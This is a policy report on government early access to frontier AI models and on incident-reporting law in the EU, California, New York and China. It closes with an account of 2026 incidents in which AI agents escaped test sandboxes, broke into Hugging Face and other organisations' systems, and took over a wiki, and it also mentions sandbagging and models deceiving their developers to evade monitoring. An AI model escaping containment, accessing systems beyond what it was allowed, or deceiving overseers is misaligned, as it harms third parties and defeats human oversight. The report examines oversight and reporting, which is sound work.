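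The 30 days come before a developer first shares its model with selected outsiders, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose Calder plans to give its model to a group of electricity companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May. Under the order, the government's access would begin around 30 January. Agencies could use February to look for security weaknesses in their own systems before the electricity companies had the model. An earlier version of the plan would have given agencies 90 days, a very long time for a company racing its rivals.

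Because the exam covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be a covered model, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. Cheap and small models are also excluded for now, including the Chinese ones that anyone can download. The government would have little to gain from early access to the Chinese models, since it would have to request it from companies that answer to the Chinese government.

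The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Calder could therefore decline to take part, or hand over its model and release it whatever the agencies found. In practice, companies may treat the 30 days as more than a suggestion. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days. Analysts quoted by the Wall Street Journal thought companies might also fear that security officials would call a model risky and slow its release.

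The order left developers with two overlapping channels. Some officials complained that it assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. By October, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI had a role in the new framework, but the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. In November President Trump replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Regular contact depends on knowing whom to call, so a company that had spent the summer getting to know Cairncross's office had to start again with his successor.

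### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But those three companies and Meta had not seen the details of the final version when they were invited to a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. At the briefing, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. They also planned a public event later that month to promote it.

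The government has only partly explained why it withholds details. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has argued that national security tests may contain classified information. It also quotes a spokesperson as saying that even when things are unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The spokesperson said this before the briefing, and afterwards the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Officials intended to share the criteria for covered models only with the developers and researchers who needed them.

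Critics on the right objected that secrecy could turn a voluntary scheme into a compulsory one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, accused President Trump of failing to protect the public from AI. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that challenges what it sees as abuses of executive power, complained that nobody could tell who took part, how the government chose them or what legal authority it was using. It feared that officials could influence which models reach the market and who gets to use them.

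By September a coalition from both sides wanted the text published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also objects on competition grounds, because the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small company would have to decide, without having read the terms, whether to submit its most valuable product for review, while its biggest competitors had been able to comment on those terms. Some in the industry expected companies that had not been briefed to stay out.

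A columnist in Semafor's *View* partly defends keeping the tests secret. The columnist argues that the government is not hiding a finished safety test from the public, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the real use of early access is to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it has good reason to keep private. The columnist concedes that secret tests for drugs or cars would inspire little confidence.

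This is a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile state would learn which attacks worry the NSA. It is a much weaker reason to keep the framework secret, because the order treats the framework and the tests separately. The government could publish who may apply, how long a review takes and who sees the model without revealing the test questions.

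*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued four agencies for them. The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, almost all of them blacked out. It revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

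Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration had reached an agreement with the group in September but declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

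The index of withheld records at least confirms that the framework exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) identifies it as a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, so the public had those details by early November. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material, unless the document contains both kinds. If it does, the government could in principle release the unclassified parts, but it says no part can reasonably be separated out.

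Meanwhile, companies are using the framework. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). But companies don't have to disclose the results or even that they took part. If Calder announced that it had "completed government review", a customer could not find out what the review involved or whether the model had done badly.

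### Britain's testers

UK AISI does much the same job as CAISI and also relies on companies' consent. It has regularly tested leading developers' models before release, and in the spring of 2026 it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Mythos directly. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, described this early access as "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Narayan also said that the government would consider regulation to require testing before release if necessary, which suggests that ministers think companies could end the present arrangement.

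A foreign government can also disrupt contact. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. A senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. Anthropic appears to have agreed, and did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a group of American organisations.

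The effect was serious but partial. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that it did not have access to Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. British officials had an excellent relationship with the developers of both models, but this secured them access to only one.

### The Information Commissioner and the ten pledges

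Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talks to many of the same companies about personal data. After the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the ICO told Reuters that it "undertakes regular proactive supervisory engagement with AI developers", including those two. The phrase could describe anything from monthly inspections to one informal meeting a year.

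In October the ICO published a report with some details of the engagement. The engagement was a supervision programme that originally covered eleven developers and dealt with how they use personal data to train models. The regulator gathered information from the companies and compared their practices with particular articles of the UK's data protection law, such as those on people's right to see their data and to object to its use.

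TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO found companies had not shown why they needed each type of personal data at each stage of development, or explained whether something less intrusive, such as artificially generated data, would have been enough. Some privacy notices were vague, with statements that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Others spread the information across several documents.

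Ten companies promised clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of whether their safeguards work. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO is monitoring their progress, but its announcement refers to changes that the companies "have made, or committed to make", without separating the finished changes from the promised ones.

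Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* is critical of the commitments because existing law already covers the practices that worry the ICO. That is a fair criticism of calling these promises an achievement, since a company gives up nothing by pledging to obey a statute. But existing law also makes these pledges easier to check than most promises about dangerous capabilities. A regulator can compare a privacy notice with the law, whereas no statute defines what it means to share "relevant information" with an "appropriate" authority.

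The eleventh developer was X.AI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. The ICO paused its engagement with X.AI after opening a formal investigation into Grok, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). Poireault's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026) reports that the investigation covers X.AI's handling of personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video. The case shows the other ten companies what may happen if friendly talks fail. CAISI and UK AISI have no similar step to take. But the pause also left the ICO without regular contact with the company it was most worried about.

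The ICO's contact with developers covers only a small part of security. Its staff might learn that a model has memorised passwords from its training data, but they have no particular reason to ask whether it can attack a power station. AI agents are increasing the overlap between the ICO's work and security. The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI about agents that bypassed protections and entered outside systems. It also intends to supervise consumer agents closely as companies bring them to market, with guidance due in spring 2027, according to Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. Malcolm adds that the ICO and its partner regulators have written to ministers urging companies to come to them before launch, which would bring the timing of the ICO's contact closer to UK AISI's.

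### Brussels asks about Mythos

In the spring of 2026, British testers were using Anthropic's Mythos while the European Commission was still in talks with the company about the model. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic on Mythos, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, but had not reached a stage "where we can speculate on potential access or not". The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* compares this with OpenAI, which had approached the Commission on its own initiative and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model built for security work.

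An official diary would show far more contact with Anthropic, but it would be a poor guide to what the Commission had obtained. Regular meetings are easy to count and promise. Anthropic could truthfully have said it was in continuing dialogue with European officials even while those officials knew very little about what its model could do.

Anthropic may not have been solely at fault. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier avoided the question and said that an offer like OpenAI's would also be an ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic. If the Commission had not asked, Anthropic had not refused, and a clear written request would at least have forced the company to give a definite answer.

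Anthropic also had a plausible reason for caution. It was limiting Mythos to a small group because the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, and the Commission had not decided who would receive even the model it had been offered. The candidates included the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital department. When asked how the Commission would protect such a model from theft, Regnier promised precautions where necessary but gave no details. The American framework at least lists the kinds of protection that should come with access, although the terms are not public.

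OpenAI's offer was also not yet final, and talks on it were due to continue that week. GPT-5.5 Cyber was a different model from the one that had alarmed governments, so European officials could not have learned from testing it what Mythos would do to their hospitals or banks. It is unclear whether the Commission ever got access to Mythos, or on what terms. The Commission's AI Office can now demand access instead of waiting for an offer.

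## What the law requires companies to report

As of December 2026, frontier developers have reporting duties under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, and China's rules on generative AI and cybersecurity. New York's RAISE Act will add more on 1 January 2027. These laws specify much of what the voluntary promises leave out, including which office to report to and usually a deadline. But they define a reportable event very differently. For example, a break-in by an AI agent could be reportable within five days under the EU AI Act but not reportable at all under SB 53.

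### The EU: Article 55 and the Code's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These companies must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also report possible corrective measures.

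Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. "Irreversible" is especially hard to apply, since even a week-long blackout in a city ends with power being restored.

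The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. If a signatory's model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to file an initial report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

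The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in places such as police reports, the press and social media, and keep their records for at least five years.

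A company could argue that the five-day deadline does not apply to a break-in that hurt nobody and damaged nothing. A cybersecurity breach is not among the outcomes that make an event a "serious incident" under Article 3(49), and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail. The AI Office could reply that the company signed a text that specifically mentions cyberattacks and sets a deadline for them. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

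The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive a report to protect trade secrets.

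Signing the Code is voluntary. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines, and that Meta did not sign. Meta still has to report serious incidents, but it never agreed to the two-day deadline and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own timetable was fast enough.

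These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. A company that fails to report risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for information. The recent amendments known as the AI Omnibus do not affect the Commission's enforcement powers (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). They did postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Article 73 sets a separate duty to report incidents involving those systems.

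### California: fifteen days, usually after someone is hurt

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

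Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the statute limits that term to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

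Under these definitions, if a foreign spy stole a copy of the model weights from Calder, the fictional developer, Calder would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was injured. But the Code of Practice lists the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The report is short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with a model's use inside the company. It is exempt from California's public records law, but the state may share it with other agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary. Smaller developers must also report, but the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

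SB 53's requirements extend to models that the public may never see. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing.

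Of the reporting duties described here, the summary comes closest to regular contact, because it is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the company writes it about itself, and it goes to an office that specialises in disasters.

### New York: 72 hours, from January

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition of a reportable incident. Under its June 2025 bill, the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, could qualify if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought its definitions close to California's.

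The amended act keeps a much shorter deadline. A large developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly can report later. Reports go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The fine can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require developers to report to the state until 1 January 2027.

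### China: hours, but for a different kind of event

China has no single law of this kind. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. These rules set no deadline in hours, and they mainly cover what a chatbot tells people.

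Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force on 1 November 2025 set deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Most network operators have four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial cyberspace office, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The operator describes the damage, the likely cause and its response, and files a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Fines under the Cybersecurity Law can reach 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, but a company that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may be treated leniently.

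On a plain reading, the duty to report within four hours applies to whoever runs the damaged network. So if a developer's model breaks into another company's system, only that company has to report it.

Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, even if the flaws have caused no harm. Western security researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use some of these reports to exploit flaws before the makers can fix them, which is a reason to ask who else will read the reports under any reporting law.

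### The laws beside the promises

| | EU | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | China (cybersecurity rules) | Voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or rights breach; the Code adds cyber breaches | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by models | Close to California's | Damage to networks or data above set thresholds | Not defined; triggers concern capabilities or publication |
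| **Who tells whom** | Provider to AI Office | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | Large developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Network operator to provincial cyberspace office | Company to "governments" or an authority it chooses |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 1 to 4 hours | None |
| **Contents** | Seven items, then root cause and patterns | Four short items | Short description and reasons | Damage, cause, response | "Relevant information" at most |
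| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records law | Modelled on California's | Largely up to the authorities | Up to the company |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | 10 million yuan | None |

The fines differ less than they appear to, because the EU's is a ceiling that the Commission may never approach. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million is trivial. Public exposure of a violation may matter more to a developer than either fine.

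### One break-in, four calendars

Suppose a customer's agent running on Calder's model breaks into the hospital supplier's network on Thursday 1 April 2027, and deliveries stop for three days. Calder traces the attack to its model on Monday 5 April. The company has signed the Code of Practice and is large enough for the American laws to apply in full.

Calder's initial report is due in Brussels by 10 April, five days after it learned of its model's involvement. The deadline would be 7 April if the halted deliveries counted as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but deliveries have resumed, so Calder would probably use the longer period. If it files on 10 April, its next update is due by 8 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July.

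At this stage, Calder does not have to report to California or New York, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. On 12 April, a hospital tells Calder that a patient died because a drug did not arrive. If Calder accepts the same day that it lost control of the model and that this caused the death, it must report to New York by 15 April and to California by 27 April. If other patients are still in danger, Calder has until 13 April to alert an appropriate authority in California. Calder's lawyers might contest all of these deadlines by arguing that the customer, not Calder, lost control of the agent.

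The death also matters for Calder's reporting to the EU. The Code's ten days run from when Calder became aware of the model's involvement, so on a literal reading Calder has until 15 April to report a death it heard about on 12 April.

If the supplier's network were in Shanghai and its losses were above the threshold, the supplier would have four hours after discovering the attack to report it. Calder would have no duty to report it under the cybersecurity rules. The voluntary promises would allow Calder to reach the end of July without telling any government anything.

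### Near misses

Now suppose the supplier's security staff stop the agent before it gets in. Calder has learned something alarming about its model, but it does not have to file an incident report in the EU, California or New York unless the agent also deceived Calder in the way the state laws describe. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting for high-risk systems as an early warning system, but when the definition of an incident requires harm, the warning comes only after harm has occurred.

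The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the AI Act never uses the term, while the Code makes near misses a reason for a company to review its risks and safety framework. Hennis sees this as a second tier of tracking below the reporting threshold.

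Some of that second tier can reach the regulator. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. If a near miss materially undermines that explanation, the company must update the report and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A final incident report must also cover patterns connected to the incident, which may include data on earlier near misses. Calder could still decide that one failed attack did not materially undermine its explanation, in which case the AI Office would not learn of the attack.

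Companies sometimes report more than they must. OpenAI filed a serious incident report in 2026 after its agents took over a German wiki, although Hennis doubts that the episode met the legal test. OpenAI has also promised its own disclosure framework. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the main thing to look for in the framework is whether it sets a threshold for misbehaviour that does no damage.

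### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their best models in-house before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and METR found in early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, as Pistillo notes. Whether the AI Act covers such models became a practical question in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

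The argument that the Act does not cover models used only in-house starts from the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to AI *systems* when a company places them on the market or puts them into service, which can include using them itself. For general-purpose *models*, the article mentions only placing on the market. Legislators evidently knew how to cover in-house use but did not do so for models. Article 3(63) also excludes from its definition models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A developer whose model did nothing except AI research might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

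The best argument that the law covers in-house models relies on Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if the company that built it integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo points out that in-house models are rarely useful on their own. They need tools, permissions and interfaces to write code or run experiments, and adding these turns a model into a system.

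The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But a question-and-answer document from the European Commission (2024) indicates that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, a class that includes nearly all frontier models. The Commission's later guidance also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the use is essential to a service for other people.

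Other parts of the Act also suggest that it applies before a model is released. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* reproduces a passage under which companies should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Developers have two weeks to notify the European Commission about the 10^25 threshold, and that period can start during training, once they know that a model will pass it. Pistillo also argues that if internal models were exempt, the Act could cover a modest in-house system while leaving out the most dangerous ones.

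Opponents can answer most of these arguments. A recital can help a court interpret a law, but it cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The passage on development may refer only to models that later go on sale. And a model that engineers use only in San Francisco is not obviously in service in the Union. Pistillo replies that the Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the Union use a system's output, as staff in a Paris office might.

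Pistillo treats the question as open and concludes that the exemptions justify limited carve-outs but hardly a total exclusion. That seems right, but the carve-outs still matter. An in-house agent that writes code for a company's products is probably covered, but a model undergoing a security test is much closer to the "testing" that Article 2(8) exempts. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

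A developer could not always avoid the reporting requirement by arguing that only a test version was involved. In the Code, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a stripped-down test version of a product already on sale may count as that product.

California's law avoids the dispute by explicitly covering internal use. China's generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

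### OpenAI changes its mind

The EU, Californian and Chinese duties all existed before the break-ins of 2026, after which OpenAI began asking for more legal duties. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. According to NDTV, the company wanted a federal law requiring developers to report serious safety incidents, strengthen their cybersecurity and let outsiders assess their models against shared standards. It also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against.

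OpenAI wants the rules to depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company, which would change who has to report. SB 53 reserves its fines for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small company with a very dangerous model can ignore its duty to report without being fined. A capability test would cover that company, provided somebody measured its model.

Congress had passed none of the main AI proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to meet the deadlines in California and New York law.

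That regulator would get information differently under each bill. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would rely heavily on evaluations and on what developers disclosed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Under that bill, Calder would have to explain its model's ability with industrial software before selling the model, but the regulator would not learn about an accident with an unreleased model through this requirement alone.

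The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see an incident before anyone wrote a report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to write as little as possible about any that happen. The draft would therefore need something like the European principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of fault. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

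Schiff and Senator Jim Banks have made a narrower proposal, which would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information with each other about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, so rivals that exchange information risk breaking it. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. Lehane said that OpenAI did not need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

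Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also exchanged threat information under an agreement since 2025, so the exemption may do more to reassure cautious lawyers than to allow new kinds of sharing. It would permit companies to warn one another without requiring them to warn a government.

### Cost, incumbents and too many reports

Critics close to the White House argue that the large companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals, NDTV reports. The suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI can afford a compliance department and a start-up might not. Even act legal, which supports reporting, expects it to require significant effort, new processes and a change in company culture.

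The present thresholds remove much of the force of this objection, because few companies train models with 10^25 operations, let alone 10^26. According to the Commission's guidance, a firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider under the AI Act only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Code also requires less detail in reports on less severe incidents and lets smaller companies simplify their Model Reports. The cost of reporting will matter most to a challenger that is about to cross a threshold, but an incident report costs that company little compared with the training run. The incumbents' advantage is a better argument against licensing or approval before release, which would be a much heavier burden.

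O'Brien and colleagues' concern about over-reporting is harder to judge. The wiki report shows that a developer will sometimes file when the law may not require it, but one case doesn't show that over-reporting is common. Narrow definitions also risk under-reporting. Under SB 53, an agent could break into a dozen companies without injuring anyone, and the state might never receive a report. A broader duty could limit the volume by requiring a few lines about each near miss and a full report only when someone is harmed.

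## What governments were told about the incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI models from several developers got into other people's computer systems. In nearly every known case, the developer was training or testing the model and had not meant it to reach those systems. The table shows when each incident happened, when the company responsible noticed, and when officials and the public found out.

| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | When a public body knew | When the public knew | Who found it |
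|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission and White House, by 23 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | European Commission, before 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model enters other outside systems | January | August | No public record | September | Anthropic |
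| Anthropic's Mythos 5 acts without permission during a UK AISI test | No public date | No public date | UK AISI, by 4 August | By 31 August | UK AISI |
| OpenAI's agents take over DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Reportedly weeks before September | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents use RubyGems | May | No public date | AI Office, by 18 September, with no formal report | 11 September | RubyGems saw the activity, outside researchers linked it to OpenAI |

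### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability with many of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents got out of an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to pass the test. They obtained credentials, some internal data and private code.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July, before anybody had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. A day later they linked the agents to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed this publicly, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

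EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission, and that he spoke of "good collaboration". Regnier would not describe the exchange. The Commission has also said that OpenAI told it before going public, which would mean it was notified on 20 or 21 July. Either date is well within the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, provided that the message contained what a formal report requires.

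OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. According to its technical report on the incident, in late May an internal team saw an agent posting on a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's network. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights that decision. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a piece of shared software, the security team found that the agents had taken control of it. The team repaired the damage, and testing resumed on 7 July.

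OpenAI told the software's maker about a security flaw on 6 July. OpenAI's published accounts mention no message to any government before the break-in, and probably no law required one. As far as the security team knew, the agents had harmed only OpenAI's own systems, so this was at most a near miss. OpenAI later found that on 26 May agents in unrelated research had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which were exposed online. It found no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

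Standing contact might have been useful in a case like this. An engineer from the team that noticed the agents in May could have mentioned them on a routine call, and a government tester might have asked what else the agents could reach. But the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand its importance. If the engineers' observations didn't reach their own leaders, they might not have reached an official either. A call between an official and OpenAI's senior security staff would probably have revealed even less.

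### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

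Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The post doesn't mention any government, but the Commission has said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, told it before publishing, which means the Commission heard within six days of the discovery.

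Anthropic's decision to disclose its three incidents is the best evidence in favour of voluntary disclosure, because the company could probably have kept quiet about them for a long time. OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in might have come out anyway, since Hugging Face had already published news of the break-in and was investigating it when OpenAI came forward.

The review also shows an advantage of telling the public as well as officials. OpenAI's announcement prompted a competitor to search its own records within two days. A confidential notice to the Commission would have had that effect only if the Commission had passed on the warning, and the AI Act's reporting deadlines don't require it to do so quickly.

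Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August in a set of overlooked transcripts, while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the break-ins. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In the September post that disclosed the incident, it wrote that it had notified "all affected parties", which does not make clear whether it also told a government.

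Anthropic did not learn of the January break-in until seven months later. It was in contact with European officials for much of that time. By July it had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse its Mythos model, while the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests. More meetings would not have revealed the break-in, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it yet.

### The incident in a government test

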